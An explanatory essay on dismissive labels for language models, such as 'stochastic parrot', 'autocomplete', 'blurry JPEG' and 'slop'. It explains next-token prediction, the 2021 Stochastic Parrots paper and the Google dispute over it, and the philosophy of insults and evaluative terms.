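# Dismissive labels for language models: insult or technical claim?

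## How language models work and where "stochastic parrot" came from

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large language models. Critics call these programs "stochastic parrots", "fancy autocomplete" and "next-word predictors", among other names. Some people use the names to describe how the programs work, others to deny that the programs can do a certain thing, and others to insult the products or the people who admire them. The term "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 research paper that defines it.

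### Drawing the next word

Before a language model processes a text, a separate program splits the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A common word such as "kettle" may be one token, while a rare one such as "psittacism" is split into several. Each token has a number, and the model computes with these numbers. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. This is called next-token prediction.

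In this simplified example, a language model receives the prompt "She put the kettle on the". Every token is a whole word, only four words have any chance of coming next, and the probabilities are made up.

| Candidate | Probability | Range on a line from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.60 | 0 to 0.60 |
| hob | 0.25 | 0.60 to 0.85 |
| counter | 0.12 | 0.85 to 0.97 |
| roof | 0.03 | 0.97 to 1 |

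The program still has to choose one word from this list. If it always took the most likely word, the kettle would go on the stove every time. Chatbots usually draw at random instead, giving each word a chance equal to its probability. The computer produces a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the word whose range contains it. On one run the number is 0.41, and the sentence continues with "stove". On a second run, with the same model and prompt, it is 0.88, and the kettle ends up on the counter. This step, called sampling, is "stochastic" because it picks the word at random according to fixed probabilities.

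The program then adds the chosen word to the text and computes a fresh list for the word after it. Following "on the stove and", words like "lit" or "waited" become likely; following "on the counter and", "plugged" does better. One early draw can therefore send a whole paragraph somewhere else. The probability of a complete text is the product of all these steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

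where the bar means "given".

Whoever runs the model can also adjust how random its output is with a setting called temperature. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, the probability of "stove" rises from 60 to 82 percent and that of "roof" drops to about 0.2 percent. At T = 2, "stove" falls to 43 percent and "roof" rises to nearly 10 percent.

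The probabilities come from training. A large model has billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, which start at random values. The training program gives the model a stretch of real text with the next token hidden, and scores it by the probability it assigned to the token that followed. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the real sentence went on with "hob", the model in the table would incur a penalty of −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If it had given "hob" a probability of 0.9, the penalty would have been about 0.11. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. This procedure determines the task and the scoring, but not how the finished network arrives at its estimates.

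### Post-training, tools and agents

A model that has had only this first round of training continues text and does little else. Given the question "What is the capital of Mali?", it might well continue with "What is the capital of Niger?", because quiz questions often come in lists. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was in roughly this state, as were the other models discussed in the 2021 paper.

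Developers now give models extensive further training, called post-training. They train them on example questions with good answers. They also have people compare pairs of answers, fit a second model to those preferences, and use its scores as a reward, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For mathematics and programming, they can skip the human judges and reward the model whenever the answer is correct or the code passes its tests. Post-training changes the list of probabilities so that "Bamako" is near the top. The probabilities now favour the kind of text that earned rewards, rather than estimating what would come next on an average web page. The model still draws one token after another. Many models also write out long working before they answer, which becomes part of the text on which the answer depends.

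Tools are a second addition. The developer sets up software that treats model output in a certain format as a request, such as to search the web or run a piece of code. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. An agent is a model running in a loop of this kind. It tries something, receives the outcome as text, and tries something else until the job is finished or it reaches a limit. A coding agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times as it edits files and runs tests. In some systems, several models pass work to one another.

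People disagree about how much any of this matters to the parrot question. In *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the paper's central passage, Salvaggio (2026) considers a chatbot that can look up whether a train has left the station. He grants that access to the timetable makes the chatbot more useful, but he thinks it changes little about meaning, since the position of the train reaches the model as more text. One could reply that the chatbot's answer now varies with where the train is, which could not have been true of a model without a live source.

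### The paper and its argument

In September 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, wrote to Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, to ask whether she had published anything on the ethical questions raised by new language models. Bender had not, and according to Simonite's *Wired* feature *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), the two decided to write a paper themselves. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other members of her team. Mitchell expected the paper to seem boring.

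*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, appeared in March 2021 at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It surveys other researchers' findings and reports no new experiments. Bender and her colleagues were worried about the growth of language models, which the figures they collected show. In 2019, Google's BERT had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text. By early 2021, another Google model, Switch-C, had 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes of training text.

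The first topic is the environmental harm and financial cost of training. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* cites an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. That figure is for an unusually compute-intensive procedure in which a computer searches through many possible designs for the network. Strubell's estimate for BERT was 1,438 pounds, less than a four-hundredth as much, as reported in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). But the paper's main objection here is about who is harmed, and it doesn't depend on the larger figure. The paper asks whether it is fair that people in the Maldives or Sudan should suffer the climate effects of ever larger English models when nobody is building comparable ones for Dhivehi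 or Sudanese Arabic. It also notes that, with the same kind of search, a gain of 0.1 points on a standard translation score cost about $150,000 in computing.

Bender and colleagues next turn to the training data, which nobody had properly documented. They argue that developers had gathered so much text that they could no longer find out what was in it, and that people harmed by its contents had no way to trace the harm. They propose budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as that budget can cover.

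The third topic, bias, follows from the second. Even a very large sample of the internet includes only people who write online and whose writing is collected. OpenAI assembled the training text for GPT-2 by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Filters narrow the sample further. One widely used collection excludes any page that contains a word from a list of about 400, mostly to do with sex. This removes pornography, but also some of the text from sites that gay and transgender people built for themselves. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also cites studies of finished models, including one that found that BERT associates phrases about disabled people with more negative words.

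The term "stochastic parrot" belongs to the last topic, fluency. Bender and colleagues hold that people in conversation rely on guesses about what the other person believes and intends. Readers do the same with a stranger's text, forming a partial picture of the writer, and they cannot easily stop when there is no writer. One of the paper's illustrations comes from researchers who gave GPT-3 a few questions and answers about a Russian mercenary group. In the same question-and-answer format, the model then produced a long, confident biography of the group's leader, with dates and campaigns, that reads as though somebody had looked it up.

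By contrast, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". In the kettle example, the stitching is the adding of one word after another, and the probabilities are the numbers in the table. "Haphazardly" is a loaded word for a process that picks "roof" only three times in a hundred. The claim about meaning is of a different kind, because the procedure alone doesn't show that anything is missing. The paper supports this claim with an earlier argument by Bender and Alexander Koller, best known for a thought experiment about an octopus, that a system trained only on the form of language has no access to what the words are about. It also cites experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from language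 tests and found that models had been relying on them. It therefore warns others in the field that effort spent on beating such tests may not bring anyone closer to machines that understand language.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns that fluent errors can cause practical harm. When Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, Israeli police arrested him. The translation was fluent, so nothing in it revealed the mistake. With generated text, there may also be no person accountable for its truth. In a footnote, the paper uses this accountability to distinguish real communicative intent from software that merely steers a model's output towards a style or topic. Salvaggio is sympathetic to the paper but questions its claim that generated text rests on no model of the reader's state of mind. He observes that a whole industry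 now tunes these systems to an imagined reader, using methods that include human feedback.

### On thin ice

In 2020 it was odd to write about text from language models as a public danger. Claude Shannon had proposed such models in the 1940s, and the earliest working ones, in the 1980s, were parts of larger systems. Bender and colleagues describe the older type as predicting each word from the words before it, usually five or fewer. In a transcription system, one component turned the sound into several possible strings of words, and the language model ranked them by how much they resembled ordinary text. If the sound fitted both "recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach", this ranking decided between them. The language model did a similar job in translation, making the candidates proposed by another component more fluent. As late as January 2022, Lynch (2022), introducing a talk by Bender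 in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, still listed the uses of language models as translation, speech recognition, information retrieval and tagging.

A model in that position does not invent anything that anyone has to believe, because the content comes from the person speaking or the writer of the foreign text. This is why Bender and her coauthors felt they were on "thin ice" with the part of the paper that gave it its name, as she recalled in an October 2024 interview published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI had begun generating text with GPT-2 and GPT-3, but most people had not, and the paper discussed what would happen if they did.

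Her memory fits the paper. Near its end, the paper discusses speech recognition, which makes captions possible for deaf people, and asks how to limit the harms of language models "used as stochastic parrots" while keeping them for that purpose. That wording applies the label to one way of using a model, whereas the famous sentence applies it to language models without that condition. Readers who saw only the famous sentence had no reason to suspect that it wasn't meant to cover captioning software. By September 2023, generating text, which had seemed a marginal use, had become the main one, and Bender (2023) asked in *ChatGP-why*, a talk for students, when, if ever, synthetic text is safe, appropriate and desirable.

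### The dispute at Google

The paper became notorious before anyone outside a small circle could read it. In late November 2020 a Google vice president, Megan Kacholia, gave Gebru until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving, to withdraw it or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues. Gebru's manager had a document listing the paper's faults, which, Simonite reports, he could read aloud to her but not send. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, the document described the paper as too bleak and stated that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems.

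Gebru offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the work and how, and set up a more open process for future reviews. Otherwise she would leave after taking time to prepare her team. The same day, she wrote to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's AI laboratory. She accused Google of silencing marginalised voices and told colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because they made no difference. The next night, 2 December, Kacholia replied that Google could not meet the conditions and that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed. Kacholia also cited the message to the mailing list as conduct unfit for a manager.

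Gebru says that Google fired her. Google has maintained that she resigned, and *Stochastic parrots*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, uses the phrase "fired (or declared to have resigned)". The two sides largely agree on the sequence of emails. She made a conditional offer to leave, and Google chose to make her departure effective immediately, against her wishes.

Gebru and Google disagree more about the review. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes both Gebru's message to the mailing list and the email that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, sent to staff. Dean wrote that reviewers had the paper for one day before the conference deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had sent it to more than 30 researchers,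 and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she began. Both accounts can be true, since showing a draft to colleagues is not the same as a formal review. Dean also wrote that somebody had approved the paper for submission.

His complaint about missing research is weaker. MIT Technology Review obtained a draft from Bender, counted 128 references, and found that the draft mentioned efforts to shrink models and measure bias but argued that they fell short. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

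It is less certain that Google pushed Gebru out because of the paper than the usual retelling suggests. In her first public statement, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, she gave her email to the mailing list as the reason. Simonite interviewed people on several sides and concluded that it was unclear who had decided to suppress the paper, or why. Some insiders told him that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with rival teams.

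Google suspended Mitchell in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. Google said she had committed several breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including removing confidential documents and other employees' private data, as reported in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) and by Fortune (2021). A source told Axios that Mitchell had been searching company email for evidence to support Gebru's claims of discrimination, while Simonite's sources described a script that collected Mitchell's own notes of such incidents. Her lawyers said Google fired her after she had raised concerns about race and gender equity. The paper is not the direct cause of her firing in any of these accounts. Google also announced on the day it fired her that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit, but it did not publish the findings.

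The effects of the quarrel are visible on the published paper's title page, which names four authors, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", with the affiliation "The Aether". Bender (2022), in slides also titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, credits three more people with the work: Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

### From language models to "AI"

An academic who saw the paper before publication told Simonite that it was "middle of the road". Its title would probably be less widely known without the dispute, although the first headlines hardly used it. Bender keeps a list of press coverage on a web page called *Stochastic Parrots*, where the early entries refer to Gebru's exit, risk and inequality in large language models, and a "hot-button research paper", but don't mention parrots.

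The phrase caught on later, as chatbots reached the public. By 2025 the paper had more than 8,000 citations, which shows its reach but not how many people agreed with it, since critics cite a paper too. Bender and colleagues found the metaphor in headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* to the *Thailand News*, and in the names of companies and products. Bill Gates mentioned it, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted that he and everybody else were stochastic parrots.

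In January 2024 the American Dialect Society, a group of scholars who study English in North America, chose its words of the year for 2023. The linguist Ben Zimmer told Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, that there were so many AI-related candidates that the organisers created a special category for them. "Stochastic parrot" won that category, ahead of "ChatGPT" and "LLM" (large language model). It was also nominated for the overall prize but did not win, according to Michigan Public's *TWTS* (2024).

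The American Dialect Society's definition shows how the phrase had changed in three years. It describes a stochastic parrot as a large language model that can generate plausible synthetic text "without having any understanding". This leaves out the training data and the probabilities that explain the word "stochastic", but keeps a judgment about the machine's mind. That judgment is also broader than the original claim, which was about reference to meaning rather than understanding in general.

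The category had "AI" in its name, and people soon applied the phrase to AI as a whole, not just language models. Bender objects to this broader use, starting with the term "AI" itself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia-style article, Bender (2026) traces the term to a funding proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956 and calls it a marketing term even then. She argues that it has never referred to one coherent set of technologies. Her examples of what is now called AI include programs that calculate a protein's shape from its amino acids, programs that play chess or Go, recommendation systems, software that matches photographs of faces, and machines that generate images or text, including large language models.

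The 2021 definition does not fit everything on the list. A program that works out good chess moves does not stitch together sequences of words, so calling it a stochastic parrot is a mistake. Mitchell makes the same correction in a 2026 post whose title denies that AI is a stochastic parrot, and Salvaggio sends his readers to that post first. Bender's own usage is narrower in one respect than the famous sentence. In the 2024 interview she applied the metaphor to large language models run "in the mode where they are text synthesis machines", which would again leave out the captioning software. She also called the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results "a stochastic parrot thing", so she can extend the name to a product whose output is generated text.

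Agents also make the phrase harder to apply. They combine a language model of the kind the paper described with tools, stored files, and often other models, so a claim about the model does not necessarily hold for the whole system. Salvaggio reached the same conclusion in another post on his newsletter, Cybernetic Forests, after looking at an Anthropic executive's diagram of how the agents in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, fit together. He wrote that he was stepping back from "stochastic parrot" for such systems and proposed "stochastic flocks" instead.

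## When a label is an insult and when it is a technical claim

A technical claim can turn out to be false, and people who care whether it is true then withdraw it or change it. Salvaggio stepped back from calling agents "stochastic parrots" because he thought the phrase no longer fitted them. Someone who used it only as an insult would have had no reason to drop it, because a pure insult makes no claim that could turn out to be false.

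People in this argument switch between the terms "description", "technical claim", "metaphor" and "insult", so each needs a definition. A description attributes features to a thing. A technical claim describes how a system works or what it can do, and argument or evidence could show it to be false. A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another and leaves the listener to work out which features carry over. "Insult" is harder to define. In *On Insults*, Daly (2018) proposes that an insult expresses a lack of due regard, and she allows that an insult may be unintended or may offend nobody. The philosopher Jerome Neu, quoted by the Prindle Institute (2024), holds that to insult is "to assert or assume dominance", which a person can also do without meaning to.

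"Stochastic parrot" is a metaphor that describes a procedure for choosing words by probability. It also makes a technical claim, that the procedure involves no reference to meaning. If a manager tells an employee that she writes like a stochastic parrot, it is an insult. Since the phrase can be both an insult and a technical claim, it is better to analyze its parts separately than to ask which of the two it is. Philosophers have analyzed such words this way for two centuries.

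### Names that carry a verdict

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, sorted names into three groups in *The Book of Fallacies* (1824). Neutral names, such as "desire" and "habit", only identify a thing. Eulogistic names, such as "industry" and "honour", add approval, and dyslogistic names, such as "lust" and "avarice", add disapproval. Bentham objected that a loaded name makes two claims at once. A person who calls a thrifty neighbour avaricious claims both that the neighbour keeps his money and that this is bad. The second claim needs an argument but doesn't get one, because it is never stated separately, where someone could challenge it.

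His best example is "innovation", which had a negative connotation at the time. A politician who disliked a reform could not easily attack it as an "improvement", because that word already grants that the change is good, so he called it an "innovation". The word literally meant only that the reform was new, so nobody could prove that he had misused it, but his listeners heard that it was new and bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still counts arguments that rest on unsettled key terms as one way of begging the question, which means assuming what one is supposed to prove.

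Flattering names also beg the question. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested in 2023, in a remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, that a different name for AI in the 1950s might have spared people much of their present confusion. Bender's complaint that "AI" has always been a marketing term is a reason to doubt Bentham's view that flattering names do little harm compared with hostile ones.

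The American philosopher Charles Stevenson studied disputes over the meaning of such a word. His article "Persuasive Definitions" appeared in the journal *Mind* in 1938, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. A persuasive definition takes a familiar word with a vague descriptive meaning and a strong emotional one. The speaker makes the descriptive meaning more precise but keeps the emotional meaning, and so redirects people's attitudes towards whatever the word now covers.

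In Stevenson's example, two people discuss a friend who has little education, talks clumsily and seldom refers to books. One concludes that the friend lacks culture. The other points to the friend's imagination, sensitivity and originality, and concludes that he has far deeper culture than many better-educated people. Both admire culture, but the second speaker has changed what counts as culture so that the admiration goes to the friend. ICAR's *Persuasive Definition*, an entry in a reference work on argumentation, objects that Stevenson accuses only the second speaker of this, when the first also chose one definition of a vague word, which happened to be the traditional one, and used it to exclude the friend.

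This objection carries over to language models. A critic may define "understanding" to require experience of the world and conclude that a chatbot has none, while an admirer may define it as the ability to use and explain words correctly and conclude that the chatbot has plenty. They may agree entirely about what the chatbot does, but each can accuse the other of tailoring the definition to the case, and both want the word because it carries respect.

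Philosophers use "thick", a name Bernard Williams introduced in 1985, for terms that both describe and evaluate, such as "selfish", "cruel" and "generous". "Bad" is thin by comparison, because calling an act bad tells us almost nothing else about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that a bad act counts as selfish only if the agent put herself ahead of others to some degree. People can investigate whether she did.

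Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that accepting a description sometimes commits a person to an evaluation. If a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect, it is rude, and anyone who accepts that description but denies that the remark is rude contradicts herself. The common reply applies the same inference to "lewd", a word whose values many people reject. If something is an overt sexual display, it would follow that it is lewd, and therefore bad in a way. Yet plenty of people accept that something is an overt sexual display and see nothing wrong with it, without contradicting themselves. Foot's defenders can answer that a word still applies when someone refuses to use it, just as a dried plum is still a prune if you dislike the word "prune".

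The reply seems right for dismissive labels, even if it fails against Foot. A user can agree that a chatbot writes one token at a time and still refuse to call it "glorified autocomplete", because "glorified" adds the claim that people overrate it. Whether they do depends on how good the chatbot is and how highly people rate it, and the token-by-token procedure doesn't settle either.

### Four questions and a check

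These older ideas suggest four questions to ask about any dismissive label.

1. What does the label describe?
2. What judgement does it add?
3. What higher standard does it imply that the thing has missed?
4. Whom does it target: the machine, its maker, its user or another person?

The check is to ask what would show the descriptive part to be false.

Replacing a label with the plainest phrase that keeps its facts helps to separate description from judgement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* recounts the logician Gottlob Frege's comparison of "dog" with "cur". Both words refer to the same animal, and swapping them does not change whether a sentence is true, but "cur" adds contempt, a difference Frege called colouring. Similarly, replacing "autocomplete on steroids" with "a large program that predicts the next token" removes the joke and the condescension but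 keeps the account of the mechanism.

The third question matters because something counts as a shortcoming only if we expected otherwise. Nobody would criticize a pocket calculator by saying it has no feelings, though it's true, because nobody expects it to have them. The answer to the fourth question can change what the same words mean. A teacher who calls a chatbot "autocomplete" is talking about software, but if she writes the word at the bottom of a student's essay, she is accusing the student of cheating or of not thinking.

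A label makes a technical claim only if some experiment, inspection or argument could count against its descriptive part. Otherwise, the speaker has only expressed an attitude, which may be perfectly reasonable but can't be tested against evidence.

### "Machine learning has become alchemy"

A dispute in December 2017, before most people had heard of language models, illustrates the questions. NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave its Test of Time award to Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht for an earlier paper. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy."

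Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that Rahimi credited the alchemists with discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, and compared these to programs that beat human Go players and recognise voices. But alchemists also believed that they could turn base metals into gold, and the scientific revolution had to overturn their theories. Rahimi observed that machine learning systems were entering healthcare and public debate, and he wanted them to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

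The descriptive part of the alchemy charge is that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others don't, and have no rigorous criteria for choosing one design over another. Hutson attributes this position to Rahimi in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, a 2018 report for *Science*. Hutson distinguishes this problem from the field's trouble with reproducing results, since a laboratory could repeat an experiment perfectly and still not know why it came out as it did.

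Rahimi had brought evidence, and some of it was wrong. A few days after the talk, he and Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, went back over three examples of trouble with gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a model's parameters in training. One example involved Adam, a popular version of the procedure. Adam keeps a running average of the squares of recent slopes. A setting called β₂, normally 0.999, fixes how much of the old average survives each step. Because the average starts at zero, its early values are too low, so Adam corrects them after step t by dividing by

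1 − β₂ᵗ

A small change in how the computer rounded numbers had broken this calculation, and the failure looked like a sign that nobody understood the method. A colleague then found that the new rounding had turned 0.999 into 1. Since 1 − 1ᵗ is zero, the program was dividing by zero. Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was a software bug, not a flaw in the algorithm.

They stood by the other two, in which adding the same numbers in a different order led to a quite different training result, because a computer rounds after each addition. They also defended a separate example, a small network on which gradient descent failed to settle. A colleague had thought this problem unfairly extreme because its condition number, a measure of how lopsided a problem is, was 10²⁰. They tried again with 10⁵ and got similar behaviour.

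So the metaphor contained a technical claim. Other people could check the examples, and when one failed, the charge became a little weaker. The 2018 paper that Hutson reports on documents more examples and suggests remedies. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, these include removing parts of an algorithm one at a time and running simple tests of whether it behaves sensibly. Removing parts would also test the charge. If developers could predict and explain the effect of each removal, they would understand their methods, and "alchemy" would be a poor description.

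Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, answered the day after the talk in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*: "It's insulting, yes. But never mind that: It's wrong!" He granted that theory had not caught up with practice, but argued that this is normal. His examples were the telescope, which came before the theory of optics, the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane, which came before the theory of flight. He added that theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

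LeCun therefore accepted most of the description but rejected the standard, which he thought had done damage before. The field had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although they worked well in many situations, and he blamed this on the lack of a guarantee that training would converge on a good solution. In his view, researchers had kept to methods they could prove things about because those were easier to analyse. He wrote that calling a whole community alchemists was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot, the founder of thermodynamics.

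LeCun's examples are good evidence that useful machines often come before explanations of how they work, but they are less help with Rahimi's worry about healthcare. People built steam engines before thermodynamics, but that would not have helped anyone decide whether a particular boiler was safe. LeCun also argued against points Rahimi had not made, as *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post by a researcher who had enjoyed the talk, points out. Recht and Rahimi wanted better experiments more than mathematical theories, and did not ask anyone to slow down. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* sides with LeCun where the aim is to get something working. But if the aim is to understand the ground, it makes sense to start where there is light and then extend it.

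Part of the trouble was the alchemy metaphor. Alchemists worked by trial and error, and their best-known goal was impossible. Rahimi was referring to the trial and error. A listener who thought of the impossible goal would take him to mean that deep learning was bound to fail, and could fairly answer that it had already succeeded.

Rahimi replied within six hours, withdrawing some of the judgement but keeping the description. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he wrote that the talk was "a plea for others to help". He agreed that alchemical approaches were important and said he had the deepest respect for people who could build working systems by intuition. He now described the problem as one of teaching. Experts talked about entire models rather than small building blocks, he said, so newcomers saw something like magic. He asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would let others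 learn what the experts knew.

LeCun agreed that simple theorems were good, but doubted that there would be any specific to neural networks. Physicists also have no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity, because of the problem itself rather than laziness. By this stage, the two were disagreeing about neural networks rather than manners. Yiran Chen, who directed a laboratory at Duke University, tried to make peace. Synced reports that he suggested LeCun had overreacted and that the two positions did not contradict each other much. LeCun still did not accept the word "alchemy". The Algorithmic Bridge's *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That's Not a Bad Thing* describes a later talk in which he called deep learning an engineering science and said Rahimi had confused this with alchemy.

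Rahimi was talking about his own field and included himself. LeCun took it as an attack on "an entire community", which is also a fair reading because the subject of Rahimi's sentence is "machine learning".

### From "autocomplete" to "clanker"

The table applies the four questions to five labels for language models and their output, ordered from most to least descriptive.

| Label | What it describes | Judgement it adds | Standard it implies | Usual target |
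|---|---|---|---|---|
| autocomplete | Writing text by predicting what comes next | It is trivial, like a phone keyboard | Having something to say | The machine, and claims about it |
| blurry JPEG | Storing the web in compressed, inexact form | Its errors pass for good copies | Fidelity to the original | The machine as a source of information |
| bullshit | Producing text with no concern for truth | It deserves contempt | Honesty | The machine, or the company that sells it |
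| slop | AI-generated content that its audience did not want | It is worthless | Care for the audience | The content and whoever posts it |
| clanker | Being a robot or an AI program | Machines are inferior | Being human | The machine, sometimes its users |

"Autocomplete" makes a technical claim, that a program writes by adding likely next words, which an engineer could check by inspecting the software. The claim is false of text diffusion models, which start with blanks or noise and fill in many positions at once. It fits ordinary chatbots better, though post-training has changed what counts as likely. Whether a system that works this way must be limited in what it can do is a separate question.

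Chiang's "blurry JPEG" comes from a February 2023 *New Yorker* essay. A JPEG is a picture file that saves space by discarding detail, a method called lossy compression. Chiang writes that ChatGPT retains much of the information on the web but never an exact sequence, so "all you will ever get is an approximation" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Large Language Models Are Blurry JPEGs of the Web*). Willison called the analogy brilliant in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*.

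Lossy compression is not a fault in itself. *Journalism is Lossy Compression* (2023), a reply to Chiang's essay, points out that reporters also leave out most of what they learn. Chiang bases his judgement on a story about photocopiers, which Althouse reproduces in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). The copiers used lossy compression and printed numbers that were "readable but incorrect" instead of visibly smudged. So Chiang's complaint is that readers can't see where detail has been lost.

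As a technical claim, the analogy can be challenged in two ways. A chatbot can recite a famous poem word for word, which is more than an approximation. A language model can also write a letter that nobody has written before, whereas a JPEG of one photograph never yields a picture of a different scene. Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) offers a different comparison for this reason. Suppose that everything people have written is one random sample of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice to make concentrate, and generating text adds randomness back. The result is a new sample of the same general kind that doesn't correspond to any particular original. On this account, Chiang was right that the model compresses text but wrong that its output is an approximation of the text it was trained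 on.

"Bullshit" is a swear word, but the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave it a precise sense: speech whose author does not care whether it is true. A liar does care, since he has to keep track of the truth to hide it. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply Frankfurt's sense to chatbots. They call text "soft" bullshit if it is written without concern for truth, and "hard" bullshit if the speaker also means to mislead the audience about his aims. They hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft form, because its designers made it to write convincing text. They prefer the word to "hallucination", the usual term for a chatbot's false statements. Bender also rejects that term, arguing that a hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing.

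Frankfurt's definition closely fits Stevenson's account of a persuasive definition. It makes a vague word precise but keeps its insulting force, and a reader who sees only the title of the 2024 paper gets the insult without the definition. The descriptive part is still open to dispute. If rewarding a model for correct answers makes it more accurate, its output does depend on what is true, at least where somebody checks. Hicks and his colleagues could reply that the model still doesn't care about truth. That may be so, but no evidence could count either way without an account of what caring would amount to in a machine.

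In May 2024 Willison defined "slop" in the title of a weblog post as the new name for "unwanted AI-generated content". Whether content is AI-generated is a matter of fact, and a publisher can answer the charge by showing that a person wrote the article, but whether it is unwanted depends on the audience. The same generated recipe may be slop to a reader who wanted a cook's experience and welcome to one who only wanted to use up some leeks. This is close to an argument by the philosopher John McDowell, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, that an outsider may be unable to predict how people apply an evaluative word without understanding the values behind it. Anyone can learn which programs are autocomplete without despising them, but predicting what people will call slop requires knowing what annoys them.

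"Clanker" is a term of abuse for battle robots in *Star Wars*, and people now use it for real robots and chatbots. It has the form of a slur. *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* (Stojnić and Lepore, 2025) describes slurs as denigrating people "purely on the basis of group membership", with examples including race, religion and ideology. "Clanker" denigrates a thing for being a machine, regardless of what it does or how well. The descriptive part is wrong only if the target isn't a machine, for instance if someone uses the word for a call-centre worker who turns out to be human. Because the word isn't about performance, improvements in AI can't refute it in the way they might refute "autocomplete" or "blurry JPEG".

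### What the speaker meant and what the phrase does

In the October 2024 interview that she and colleagues published, Bender responds to the charge that "stochastic parrot" is an insult. She explains that people who use the phrase as an insult mean that its target has no thoughts of its own. She and her coauthors likewise mean that a language model has no inner life. In her view, this is "just a description" of a model, but very insulting and dehumanising when said about people.

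She also explains the offence by saying that some people identify strongly with AI, took the phrase as an insult to it, and went on to use the phrase against other people. She had given Zimmer a similar account for his *Wall Street Journal* column in January 2024, which Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* reproduces. There she said that people who hope for human-level AI took the phrase as an insult to machines "that they have anthropomorphized (and maybe identified with)".

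This is a good defence if the speaker's intention decides the matter. *Insults, Free Speech and Offensiveness*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, argues that the wrong of an insult lies in the attempt to denigrate somebody. Hurt feelings are at most evidence that an insult has occurred. A practical reason to favour this view is that, if hurt feelings were enough, a company could turn any unwelcome finding about its product into an insult by taking offence, and critics would need the people they criticise to approve their wording.

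Daly's definition also supports Bender's position, though it does not depend on intention. If an insult expresses a lack of due regard, nobody can insult a thing that is due no regard. Most people would say a text generator is due none. Someone who believes that language models have feelings or interests would disagree, but would need to argue for that belief before complaining about the phrase.

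But the same definition weakens the appeal to what a speaker meant. Daly, in *#MeToo and Insults*, defines an insult by the gap between the respect that is due and the respect shown, not by the insulter's intentions or the insulted person's experience. Slurs are the clearest case of words that can offend regardless of the speaker's intentions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a racist who uses a slur for Italians while declaring that he loves them, and the sentence is still offensive. A speaker also can't make a slur harmless by announcing that he means only the nationality.

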